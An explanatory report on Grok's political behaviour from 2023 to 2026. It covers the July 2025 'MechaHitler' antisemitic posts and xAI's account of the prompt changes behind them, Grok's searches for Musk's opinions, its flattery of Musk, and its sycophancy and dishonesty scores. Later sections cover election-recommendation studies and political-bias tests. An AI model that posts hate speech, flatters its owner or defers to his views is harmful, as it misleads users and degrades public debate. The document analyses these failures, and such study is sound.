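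Grok's answers became far worse on 8 July. A troll account named Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok replied that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in anti-white activism, and used a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Adolf Hitler and described rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also adopted the name "MechaHitler", after a character in the 1992 video game Wolfenstein 3D. xAI suspended Grok's replies that evening and later deleted many of the posts.

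xAI's explanation came on 11 July, in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. An update to the bot's code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought back a set of old instructions that were no longer meant to be in use. They were live for 16 hours. xAI said it had tested the instructions and identified three as the cause:

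- One told Grok to be blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Another told it to work out a post's tone, context and language, and to match them in its answer.
- The last told it to write as a human would and hold people's interest, without going over what the post already said.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritise engaging the user over its "core values" and to reinforce any leanings already in the thread, including hate speech. xAI apologised, removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. It also deleted the line about politically incorrect claims that it had added at the weekend.

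### Why a few lines had so wide an effect

People at first blamed the published line about politically incorrect claims, but it seems too mild to explain what happened on 8 July. The line required such claims to be substantiated, and nobody could substantiate the idea that Hitler was the right man for the job, so a model that followed the whole line shouldn't have proposed him. The Decoder also found a similar permission in the prompt for Grok 4, which came out on 9 July, after xAI had removed it from Grok 3's prompt. Nothing on the scale of 8 July followed. The comparison is rough because Grok 4 was a different model with other instructions around that line, but it suggests that the line could not have caused the incident alone.

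There is better evidence that the old instructions caused the bad replies. xAI says it ran ablations, removing parts of the prompt to see when the bad replies stopped. This is a good way to find a cause because the model stays the same throughout. By most accounts, the private Grok app behaved normally while the public account was praising Hitler, and the faulty code served only the public account. A badly retrained model would probably have misbehaved in both places, unless xAI had installed it only on X.

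Still, xAI's statement gave its conclusions without its test results, and outdated code was a less embarrassing explanation than a decision to make Grok more provocative. Willison noticed that the line about offending people who are politically correct appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts, as one would expect if it came from old code. Its absence also means that people who had read the published prompt did not know all of Grok's instructions.

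Grok's reply about Democrats seems to have come before the update on the night of 7 July. So do several replies in which it agreed that Jewish executives were behind subversive themes in Hollywood films. If so, the old instructions can't have caused these replies, but the weekend's edit might have. Walls reported that this edit also removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about X posts and search results.

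Much of the escalation came from Grok imitating the users it was replying to. It was often continuing a thread in which people were trying to get an outrageous answer, and it had been instructed to match their tone, so its most likely next post was another antisemitic joke. The name "MechaHitler" also seems to have come from a user, who offered it to Grok as one of two choices. Musk gave a version of this explanation on 9 July, when he said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". But Engadget reported that Grok sometimes made Nazi references without any such encouragement.

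Solomon Messing, a professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, told Engadget that Musk wasn't necessarily wrong but that manipulation did not fully explain the posts. He thought a change in training was more likely than a change in the prompt. If one line in a prompt was all that had kept Grok from Nazi rhetoric, he said, that would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, also thought it credulous to blame a prompt update. Musk had talked for weeks about retraining Grok, so Messing may be right, but he had no inside information, and nobody has published evidence of a new training run that week. His objection better explains why Grok was so easy to manipulate. The old instructions could have set off the posts, while weak training against hate speech allowed them to become so extreme.

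Another possibility is that Grok slipped into a different persona. Researchers had found earlier in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure computer code could start giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects, as though it had inferred that it was a bad character. GPT-4.1 similarly gave extreme answers after Graham and colleagues trained it on dry right-leaning economics. In July, xAI's instructions described someone who enjoys offending people, and much of what such people write online is bigoted. Once Grok had posted a few antisemitic replies in a thread, they became part of the text it was continuing, which would have made it more likely to stay in character.

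This would explain why Grok went further than the posts it was answering. But the experiments involved training, not prompts, and nobody outside xAI has tested the idea on the version of Grok that was running that day. So there is some direct evidence that the old instructions and imitation played a role, though most of it comes from xAI. Retraining and a change of persona are only plausible explanations.

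Probably no one at xAI wanted this result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of Musk's plans for AI, argued that it served neither Musk's interests nor his intentions, and noted that X had quickly silenced the bot. Goedecke called it a failure of degree, because Musk had wanted Grok to be more right-wing, "just not quite that right-wing".

### New instructions for Grok 4

Within days of its release, Grok 4 was sometimes giving its surname as MechaHitler, because it searched the web when asked and found the jokes about MechaHitler. When a user asked what it thought about a controversial subject, it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion first.

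xAI acknowledged both faults on 15 July and changed the prompt, as Willison (2025) recorded. It told Grok that answers must come from its own independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". On questions about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences, it wrote that outside sources "cannot be trusted" and that Grok should rely on its own knowledge and values.

Like the block in February, that second instruction told Grok to disregard a class of sources, but it is easier to defend. xAI announced it and published the text, and a chatbot that takes its persona from reports of its last scandal is likely to repeat the behaviour. But the instruction also applies when a user asks whether Grok has a record of political bias, and the best evidence on that comes from outsiders.

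Musk continued to object to particular answers. When Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he promised to fix it by morning, and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his long-standing worries, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). The change replaced one contestable judgement with another that Grok's owner shared, rather than correcting a factual error.

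The New York Times later tested the effect of the prompts alone by asking Grok the same 41 political questions under successive versions of them. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that the edits generally favoured conservative positions and that some followed complaints from Musk.

### Praise of Musk in November 2025

xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025, after two weeks of trying it out on unsuspecting users and refining it with their feedback. Around the same time, people on X discovered that Grok praised Musk extravagantly when they asked about him or compared him with other famous people. It ranked him as "the world's top human".

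Musk blamed adversarial prompting, meaning questions designed to manipulate the model. That could explain some of the sillier comparisons, which users were plainly competing to produce, but it is less convincing where people had simply asked Grok to describe him. No instruction to flatter Musk has come to light. The July instruction to disregard his stated beliefs would not have prevented the flattery, because Grok could praise him without drawing on those beliefs.

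xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published the same day as the model, contains a possible clue. xAI measured sycophancy by asking factual questions to which the user had added a wrong suggestion, such as that baking soda contains nitrogen, and checking whether the model went along with it. For dishonesty, it gave the model a reason to lie and counted how often its answer contradicted what it had said it believed in a neutral setting. Lower scores are better on both.

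| Measure | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, reasoning first | Grok 4.1, answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Dishonesty | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

Sycophancy roughly tripled from Grok 4 to Grok 4.1. xAI still wrote that training the model to be less sycophantic had worked, which can only mean that the score would have been even higher without it. For Grok 4, the company had relied mainly on instructions in the system prompt to discourage flattery and lying, while for Grok 4.1 it reported training against them. Feedback from live users may have made the model more sycophantic, if they preferred answers that agreed with them.

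A model that accepts a wrong hint about baking soda will probably also accept a question's assumption that Musk is great, so the scores offer some support for Musk's explanation. But they can't explain why so much of the flattery concerned him. The test contains nothing about Musk, and a model that was merely suggestible should have insulted him as readily as it praised him.

### What xAI's model cards report about political answers

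xAI published a measurement of political bias in the Grok 4 model card. It wrote pairs of questions with the two sides swapped, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and whether liberals are more violent than conservatives. Another model compared the two answers for differences in sentiment and scored each pair 0 for no bias, 0.5 for some bias and 1 for significant bias. xAI called this "soft bias", because two answers can contain the same facts and still differ in how forcefully or favourably they present them.

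This is close to the matched test that Musk's screenshots lacked. Grok 4 averaged 0.36, so between 36% and 72% of the pairs were biased, depending on how many of the biased pairs scored 1 rather than 0.5. The score does not measure the direction of the bias, so Grok could have favoured conservatives throughout, liberals throughout, or each half the time.

xAI said that instructions in the system prompt had sharply reduced political bias, but gave no score without them. It also measured only the API version. Its stated reason for worrying about bias was that Grok's presence on X could influence public debate, yet the account that answers posts on X runs on a different prompt, and that account had caused the trouble in May and July.

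The Grok 4.1 model card has no measure of political bias. Grok 4 Fast is a cheaper model from September 2025. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) mentions a fixed instruction that precedes every API conversation and reminds the model of the company's safety policy. Researchers who use that API are therefore testing a model that already has instructions, even if they supply none.

In 2026 xAI's safety reporting concentrated on dangers other than political bias. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control, weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation. Musk had called that model "BASED" in February when comparing its political answers with those of its rivals. xAI's list of safety areas for Grok 4.6 includes biology, cyberattacks, mental health and "behaviors", a category that could include political bias, though the list doesn't name it. Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September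 2026.

Outsiders can see that Grok's political answers change between releases, but they can't see why. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 on abortion and found large differences in which users got a definite answer and in what that answer was. xAI may have intended these differences, or they may have been a side effect of other training decisions.

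Changes to the prompt alone are easier to detect. Kröger and Barkett described a method that needs only a chatbot's answers. An auditor asks the same general questions before and after a suspected change, converts the answers into numbers that represent their meaning, and checks whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. They tested it on Grok 4 with its published prompt and with a version they had rewritten to favour conservative Christian views. The method classified all 50 comparisons correctly, including 13 in which the prompt had not changed. It would probably have flagged the edits of May and July 2025 within hours, regardless of what xAI had published on GitHub. But it flags almost any change, even a corrected typo, so someone would still have to read the answers to find out whether Grok's politics had changed.

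## What Grok looks up before it answers political questions

Grok often searches the web and X before it answers a question about current politics, so its answers can change even if xAI doesn't change the model or its instructions. Checking Grok's prompt would not reveal changes in the material it finds.

### How a search can slant an answer

If someone asks a chatbot whether their city should hire more police, the chatbot first has to turn the question into search terms. It could reasonably search for "violent crime rate" or "police misconduct settlements", but the two searches lead to different articles.

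The chatbot opens some of the pages that the search returns. Which ones it reads depends partly on the search engine's ranking and partly on access. Some newspapers block AI companies' software, while parties and campaign groups usually want as many readers as possible. A developer can also exclude sources, as someone at xAI did in February 2025 with pages that accused Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation.

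The chatbot then selects passages, and its selection can make an accurate answer one-sided. For example, a long article might report both that crime fell after a city hired more officers and that arrests for minor offences rose, but the answer might mention only the fall in crime.

Last, the chatbot reaches a conclusion. The model's own leanings matter most here, because it has to judge which passages are reliable and weigh safer streets against extra arrests. These leanings can outweigh the sources. For example, Truth Search, the chatbot on Trump's social network, cited only conservative outlets and still scored as liberal.

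Small preferences can add up as a chatbot researches an answer. If it never searches for police misconduct, for example, it can't quote an article about it. Readers will struggle to notice these preferences because the sources are real and the quotations are accurate.

Other chatbots share this problem. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. Only about 36% contained a factual error, so more than half of the failing answers had none.

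### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

Within a couple of days of Grok 4's release in July 2025, users who opened its list of search steps found that it looked up the views of its owner, Elon Musk, before answering some political questions. Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for posts from Musk's account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, and then answered "Israel". Other users saw it do the same for questions about abortion and American immigration, but not for a question about the best kind of mango.

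That search specified both the keywords and the source, so its results could not include anything anyone else had written about the war, even though xAI had recently told Grok to look for sources representing all parties.

Willison found no instruction in the system prompt to consult Musk. He guessed that Grok looked up Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. When he asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, Grok searched more widely and wrote a much longer answer.

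xAI gave nearly the same explanation on 15 July. Asked what it thought, the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that as a product of xAI it could find out what the company or Musk had said and align itself with that. Willison's change of wording supports this account, though he tried it only a few times. It doesn't explain why the model treated its owner's opinion as a substitute for its own. Something in xAI's training may have encouraged this, or the model may have picked up from ordinary text that products speak for the companies that make them.

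xAI's fix, the new line in the system prompt against relying on Musk's stated beliefs, deals with the behaviour users had caught. But a search for "cost of illegal immigration" would comply with the new line, and few people reading the list of steps would find it odd.

### Who to vote for in 479 American races

The best evidence on Grok's less obvious searches comes from a test run by Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. Convovo asked xAI's Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and state governor. It used the APIs, with each company's own web search switched on.

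The Taiwanese news article *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reconstructs the method and counts from Convovo's public code and data. The researchers ran the test from New York on 21 October. They named the race but gave no candidates or parties, so the models had to identify the candidates. They told the models to name one candidate without hedging, and asked each question three times. They sorted the answers by their opening words and read the unclear ones themselves.

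Among answers that named a major-party candidate, Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time (952 of 1,038) and GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time (1,082 of 1,111). These percentages exclude refusals, which are included in the table and were common even though the question included an instruction not to hedge.

| Answer | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 952 (66.2%) | 29 (2.0%) |
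| Democrat | 86 (6.0%) | 1,082 (75.3%) |
| Refusal | 375 (26.1%) | 313 (21.8%) |
| Independent or other | 24 (1.7%) | 13 (0.9%) |
| All answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |

Someone asking Grok this question through the API would have got a Republican's name about two-thirds of the time. The 92% figure is still the right measure of which party Grok favors when it picks a candidate, but the title of IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* wrongly suggests that it is a share of races.

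The three answers about each race are not independent, so the evidence is closer to 479 observations than to 1,437, but the results are so lopsided that this hardly matters.

The two models chose the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races, almost entirely because one usually chose Republicans and the other usually chose Democrats. If they had picked at random, with one naming Republicans 92% of the time and the other naming Democrats 97% of the time, they would have agreed in about 10% of races.

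GPT and Grok did not simply recommend whoever was likely to win, as their picks in safe districts show. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. Grok was about as Republican in those districts as elsewhere if its other 25 results were refusals, but noticeably less so if they were Democrats.

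Grok's recommendations depended partly on the individual candidates. Parikh said it was more likely to recommend the Democrat when the Republican faced a serious controversy, such as allegations of sexual harassment or of Nazi sympathies.

### What the two models searched for

Before reading any pages, GPT more often searched for the candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok more often searched for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. American voters have tended to trust Democrats more on healthcare and abortion, and Republicans more on most of Grok's topics, so each model was comparing the candidates on issues that favored the party it went on to choose.

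GPT also searched for Democratic candidates more often than for Republicans, and sometimes did not search for the Republican at all. Grok was more likely to look up both, so its research was fairer in this respect, though its recommendations were nearly as one-sided as GPT's.

Grok cited nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia, OpenSecrets and VoteSmart. But 39% of its answers also cited a voter guide for conservative Christians, 23% cited the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, and 41% cited X. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. OpenAI has content partnerships with the last three, so business deals may have affected which sources GPT used as much as any political preference did.

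The question probably encouraged Grok to use partisan guides, because Convovo demanded that it recommend a candidate. Campaign groups' voter guides make recommendations, while Ballotpedia only lists the candidates. That would explain why Grok used voter guides, but not why it favoured conservative ones, since unions and progressive groups publish guides too.

Musk gave more than $445 million to political groups during the 2026 election cycle, mostly to support Republicans, so some people will suspect that he ordered the result. Convovo's data can't show whether he did. Grok's maker had not commented on the study when the first reports came out, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*.

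### The tests without search

To find out how much the searches mattered, Parikh switched them off. At the request of the news site TechCrunch, he gave the models the candidates' names in a sample of 30 races. GPT chose the Democrat in 24, the Republican in one, and declined in five. Grok declined in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three.

Convovo then ran all 479 races without search, listing each candidate's name and party. 林 reports that Grok refused all three times in 441 races (92%), while GPT did so in 43 (9%).

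Parikh concluded that GPT "has mostly decided already" and that its preference is "in the weights", the numbers a model learns during training. He thought Grok's choices depended on its search terms and sources.

He is probably right about GPT. It chose Democrats in 24 of the 25 races in which it made a choice without reading anything, so its preference did not come from searching Wikipedia or Reddit, though its searches may have strengthened it.

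The evidence on Grok is weaker because its refusals don't show which candidate it would have chosen. It chose a Democrat three times, which is slight evidence that the model has no Republican lean of its own, but three answers are too few to rely on.

The wording also changed. Convovo gave only the name of the race in the main test, but listed the candidates and their parties in the version that produced those 441 refusals. A request to choose between two named politicians with party labels looks much more like the questions developers train chatbots to decline. Grok may have refused because of the list rather than because it had nothing to read.

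Convovo added no system prompt, but every request to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens, or roughly 900 English words, that the researchers could neither see nor remove. This hidden text may only describe Grok's search tools, but it could also include guidance on political questions or on which sources to trust. In July 2025, for example, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. A similar instruction could push Grok away from the Associated Press and towards a voter guide.

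Grok's searches are also hard to separate from its weights. Grok searched for immigration and crime before it had seen any results, so its training or hidden instructions had already influenced the outcome. The conservative sources it found may then have produced the rest of the lean. A better test would ask the same question but give Grok the pages GPT had found, and GPT the pages Grok had found. If Grok then recommended mostly Democrats, its sources would be the main cause of the lean, but if it still recommended Republicans, the lean would have to come from how it uses the pages.

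### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI replied that Convovo's test did not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT, because it used a developer interface and a prompt that explicitly demanded a recommendation. Convovo's own check supports this, since both ChatGPT and Grok declined to answer when the researchers put the same question to the consumer apps. Parikh countered that simple prompts could get round the refusals, and that the apps' recommendations then largely matched his earlier results.

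CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), published in November by a Princeton research centre on technology policy, describes a larger test of the consumer product. In the last days before the election, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked questions about the election in their own accounts, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

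OpenAI is therefore right that ordinary users rarely get the answers Convovo recorded. But in the same experiment, answers given with memory on moved slightly towards the user's own party, by roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Although the sources and tone hardly differed, the answers emphasised different things, a kind of slant that can arise when a chatbot selects passages. The figures are preliminary.

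The Princeton experiment did not include Grok. OpenAI's objection doesn't cover the many products that other companies build on these APIs, which may lack the consumer apps' refusals. People can also ask about an election without asking for a candidate's name. Parikh worried mainly about broader conversations, such as which issues matter most in a race, because a chatbot may answer those questions freely and bring in its preferred subjects.

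### Grok with and without X in Japan

In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) tested the common assumption that letting Grok read X pushes it to the right. During Japan's general election of February 2026, they invented voters who differed in sex, region, type of area and, in most cases, one political opinion. They then asked five models which of eleven parties each voter should support, making 36,300 queries over seven days. Two of the five were the same model, Grok 4.1 Fast, told in one setting to search the web and in the other to search both the web and X. The rest of the request stayed the same, which makes this a much cleaner comparison than turning search off.

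When Grok was allowed to use X, it cited X more than any other site, but its recommendations barely changed. The governing Liberal Democratic Party, which is conservative, lost 1.4 percentage points, and the Communist Party lost 1.0. Reiwa Shinsengumi, a party of the radical left, gained 1.9, and two other left-of-centre parties gained about half a point each, giving the left a net gain of about two points. Miyazaki and Hall suggest that Japanese candidates of every leaning use X, so Grok found a broader mix of opinion there than it might in the United States.

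The small average may understate how much sources can matter. In 24 of the 25 versions of the question, the imaginary voter had stated an opinion, and these opinions affected Grok's recommendations far more than anything else did. Opposing changes to Japan's constitution raised the chance that Grok with X would recommend the Communists by 98 points, which left almost no room for its sources to affect the result. When the voter gave no opinion, Grok recommended the Liberal Democrats 49.8% of the time with the web alone and 40.7% with X as well. Each figure rests on only about 300 answers, so part of the gap may be chance, but the gap suggests that sources have more influence when the user states no views, as in Convovo's test.

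The paper's title refers to its finding that left-leaning opinions led every model to the Communist Party, even though other parties held the same positions. A follow-up in March found the same pattern in four stronger models, including Grok 4.20.

Miyazaki and Hall trace this to what the models can read. Major Japanese newspapers block AI companies' software, while the Communist Party keeps its website open and publishes its own newspaper, *Akahata*, there. In a separate test, they asked the models to classify web addresses as news or public relations, and the models often classified *Akahata* as news. The mistake is understandable because *Akahata* has a masthead, signed editorials and articles that look like those in other newspapers.

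Open access probably helps the party, but it doesn't fully explain Grok's results. National newspapers were the main source in 48% of Grok's answers with the web alone and 41% with X. GPT-5 Mini relied far more on party websites, which were its main source in 42% of answers. If reading the Communists' own pages were the main cause, GPT-5 Mini should have shown the largest shift towards them, but Grok did. The models may also have learned from their training text that the Communist Party is the best-known opponent of changing the constitution.

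Grok never declined to recommend a party in Japan, whereas GPT-5 Mini declined a fifth of the time, most often when the voter stated no opinion (55%). GPT-5 Mini also declined more often for voters with right-leaning opinions (21%) than for those with left-leaning ones (16%), and the rate exceeded 37% when the right-leaning opinion was about foreign workers or permanent residency. A model that recommends parties more readily to one side has a political effect even if each recommendation is sensible. Convovo's percentages for the two parties exclude refusals, so they would not show such a pattern.

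### Changing sources in Spain

In Spain, researchers at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya and the firm Science 4 Insights followed four chatbots' voting advice through 2026. Segre's *La IA vira hacia la derecha* reports that in November, shortly before an election, Grok recommended a party in 44.7% of its answers, ChatGPT in 25.4%, and Gemini and Claude in fewer than 2%. The chatbots often gave this advice after a disclaimer about being impartial. Whether Grok or ChatGPT refuses to recommend a party evidently depends on the question and perhaps on the country.

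The Socialists' share of ChatGPT's direct recommendations fell from 44.6% in October to 20.9% in November. Over the same month, ChatGPT started citing pages with opinion polls and fact-checks, having previously relied more on official sites. Grok mostly consulted news media. Cristina Aced, one of the researchers, thought that changes in the sources had moved the advice to the right, and that the chatbots' owners had probably not altered the models. The researchers did not test this, and an update to ChatGPT could have had the same effect.

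Aced also noticed that the chatbots tended to suggest progressive parties when people asked about equality or social policy, and conservative ones when they asked about security or immigration. A Spanish voter who asked about immigration had chosen the subject, but in Convovo's test Grok searched for immigration and crime even though the user had mentioned no issue.

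## How Grok scored on political tests from 2023 to 2026

In Convovo's 2026 election test, Grok searched the web and recommended mostly Republicans. Most tests of its politics instead measure its views on subjects such as taxes, abortion and the death penalty. The first of these tests placed Grok on the left. Later results vary, partly because xAI kept changing Grok and partly because the testers measured different things.

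### The first test and Musk's reply

xAI opened Grok to X's premium subscribers on 8 December 2023. The same day, David Rozado posted its result on the Political Compass, the questionnaire he had already given ChatGPT. According to Business Insider India's *Elon Musk vows to change his AI chatbot* (2023), both chatbots came out as left-leaning and libertarian, and Grok appeared to be further left.

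Musk replied that the chart "exaggerates the situation", but that xAI was "taking immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral". He also called some of the questions ridiculous, among them the proposition that what is good for the most successful corporations is always, ultimately, good for everyone. The complaint is fair because the word "always" gives even a firm supporter of business a reason to disagree, and disagreeing counts as left-wing. But the same wording would have moved ChatGPT's score to the left too, so it doesn't explain why Grok, which was sold as an alternative to ChatGPT, scored so much like it.

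Musk had another explanation, telling users that the internet was "overrun with woke nonsense", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's anti-woke chatbot Grok is too woke for its audience*. Grok may well have picked up its leanings from its training text, as he suggested. But OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on much the same internet, yet Musk had accused OpenAI of teaching its chatbot to lie.

Igor Babuschkin of xAI contacted Rozado within minutes to ask about his method, and Rozado praised the team's dedication. Marginal Revolution's *What is the political orientation of GROK?* (2023) quotes Rozado's conclusion that Grok's answers to political questions "tend to often be left of center".

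### Rozado's later rankings

Grok was also among the 24 chatbots that Rozado tested for his 2024 paper. Like most of the others, it scored left of centre, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left*. Mowshowitz pointed out that Grok's "fun mode", a setting for jokes and sarcasm, was more liberal than the median model and scored as a "Democratic Mainstay", Pew's category for loyal and fairly moderate Democrats. The "rebellious streak" that xAI had advertised evidently affected Grok's manner more than its politics.

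For his 2025 ranking, Rozado relied less on questionnaires and combined four measures: the partisan phrases in a model's writing, the slant of its policy advice, its tone towards 290 public figures, and its answers to three questionnaires, each given ten times. He put the four results on a common scale, based on how far each model was from the average model, and took their mean. Grok Beta ranked as the second least biased of 20 chatbots, behind a small Google model. OpenAI's GPT-4o was 17th, and two of Google's larger models came last.

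A high place in this ranking means only that a model was less biased than the models ranked below it. Rozado still found a moderate left lean in Grok and the other models near the top, and he warned that a different mix of measures might change the order.

xAI's next model moved further towards the centre. Rozado, in *New results of state of the art LLMs*, gave four questionnaires to the leading models of spring 2025, and Grok 3 was closer to the centre on average than the rest. A column by Hein (2025) names its rivals as Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. Grok 3 was the most central of the five on all but one of the questionnaires. It even crossed slightly to the conservative side on the Eysenck test, which takes its name from a British psychologist. Rozado's results therefore suggest that Grok moved towards the centre between late 2023 and early 2025, though he changed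 both the questionnaires and the competitors along the way.

### What 10,000 Americans saw in the answers

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, tested whether ordinary readers notice a slant in models' answers, which a questionnaire can't show. They asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions on subjects including transgender rights, school vouchers and birthright citizenship. Then they showed pairs of answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 people in the United States and asked about the answers' partisan slant. They collected 180,126 judgements, an average of 18 per person.

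*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the answers from all eight companies' models, and Democrats saw one for seven of the eight companies. Republicans thought the slant was stronger, but the result is hard to dismiss as partisan grievance because Democrats saw it too.

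One question was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba replied that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". The reply didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and readers rated it left-leaning. They rated an answer from Google neutral and one from Amazon's Nova fairly right-leaning, so they saw slants in both directions.

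The often-cited result that Grok is the most left-wing chatbot comes from a later round of this research. In the May 2025 version, OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived left slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's came second among both Republican and Democratic readers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) likewise ranks OpenAI as the most slanted and Google as the most neutral.

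Grok ranked first when the researchers repeated the exercise with the major models available by late summer 2025, as Hall describes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. All the major models except Gemini were rated noticeably left-leaning, and Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five. The May version averaged all of a company's models, while the later one seems to have compared one from each company. xAI had also released Grok 4 in July, and either change could have altered Grok's rank. Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta, which competes with xAI, but the ratings came from members of the public who couldn't see which model had written each answer.

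Readers might see a true but unwelcome statement as biased, so their impressions of slant don't measure accuracy. Westwood and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because they mostly chose questions on which people weigh values differently and members of both parties noticed the slant.

### What the raters preferred

Westwood and colleagues also instructed models to take a neutral stance. The new answers contained more words such as "balance" and "complex", and readers found them less biased and of higher quality. Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models.

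In the later round, Republicans rated right-leaning answers more highly than other people did, and Democrats did the same for left-leaning ones. But Free Systems reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a slant much higher in quality. Musk promoted Grok in 2026 by mocking chatbots that equivocated, so he was advertising the opposite of what these readers said they liked. The result also counts against Rozado's prediction that people would choose chatbots that confirmed their views, though rating an anonymous answer in a survey is different from choosing a product.

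Even Hall sees limits to neutrality. Hall wants models to lay out the competing positions when a question depends on values, but to state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. In February 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Musk's tweeting of memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that each person should decide. Google quickly fixed the answer.

### Grok's answers before and after the July 2025 edits

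The New York Times tested xAI's successive system prompts by putting 41 questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API. By 11 July 2025, Grok's answers had moved right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. They had moved left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times's report as quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

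An edit meant to make Grok less "woke" therefore had the opposite effect on some of the subjects most associated with the word. The model may have followed a general instruction only where its training allowed, or the instruction may have had effects that nobody at xAI predicted. The Times took the result as a sign that Musk had limited control over Grok's answers.

The heise online article *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the "MechaHitler" posts shifted Grok's answers significantly to the left, and that xAI reversed the shift within days.

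In one example The Decoder gives from the Times's test, Grok was asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the instructions of 16 May, it said that it couldn't answer "without neutral statistics". Under those of 6 July, it said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. In June, Musk had complained about a reply that called right-wing violence more deadly, a claim that several studies support. That reply and the July answer don't strictly contradict each other, since one is about deaths and the other about incidents, but they would give a reader opposite impressions.

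The other example was the number of genders, which Grok called "potentially infinite" on 8 July. Three days later it dismissed that idea as "subjective fluff" and said there were two. Grok's answer to this prominent social question moved sharply right while its answers to many others moved left, so an average for social issues would have hidden the shift.

The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The American raters saw ChatGPT's answers as left-leaning, so this resemblance doesn't make the business version centrist. But the difference between the two versions of Grok may explain why those raters put it furthest left in the same summer that the Times found it moving right. Researchers usually collect answers through the API, without xAI's instructions for X.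 If Westwood and colleagues did the same, their raters were judging a different version of Grok from the one people used on X.

### Strong opinions on both sides

Grok 4's answers looked moderate on average, but few were moderate individually. For *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, Promptfoo, a company that makes software for testing language models, gave Grok 4 and three rivals 2,500 political statements and told them to agree or disagree in one sentence, without hedging. Another language model rated each reply from 0 (strongly right) to 1 (strongly left). Grok 4 averaged 0.655, left of the 0.5 midpoint. Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.646, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.718 and GPT-4.1 0.745.

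Yet 68% of Grok's answers were at one extreme or the other, compared with 31% of GPT-4.1's. Only 2% of Grok's answers were near the middle. Grok strongly agreed that corporate taxes should be lower and that companies should share their profits with workers. It also strongly agreed that free-market capitalism is the best way to lift people out of poverty and that the national minimum wage should be $15 an hour.

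A person could hold all four views, but Grok's answers may also reflect a tendency to agree with any statement. That tendency can't fully explain the pattern, because Grok strongly opposed public ownership of utilities. The instruction not to hedge must also have made some answers more extreme, though the other three models received the same instruction and gave fewer extreme answers.

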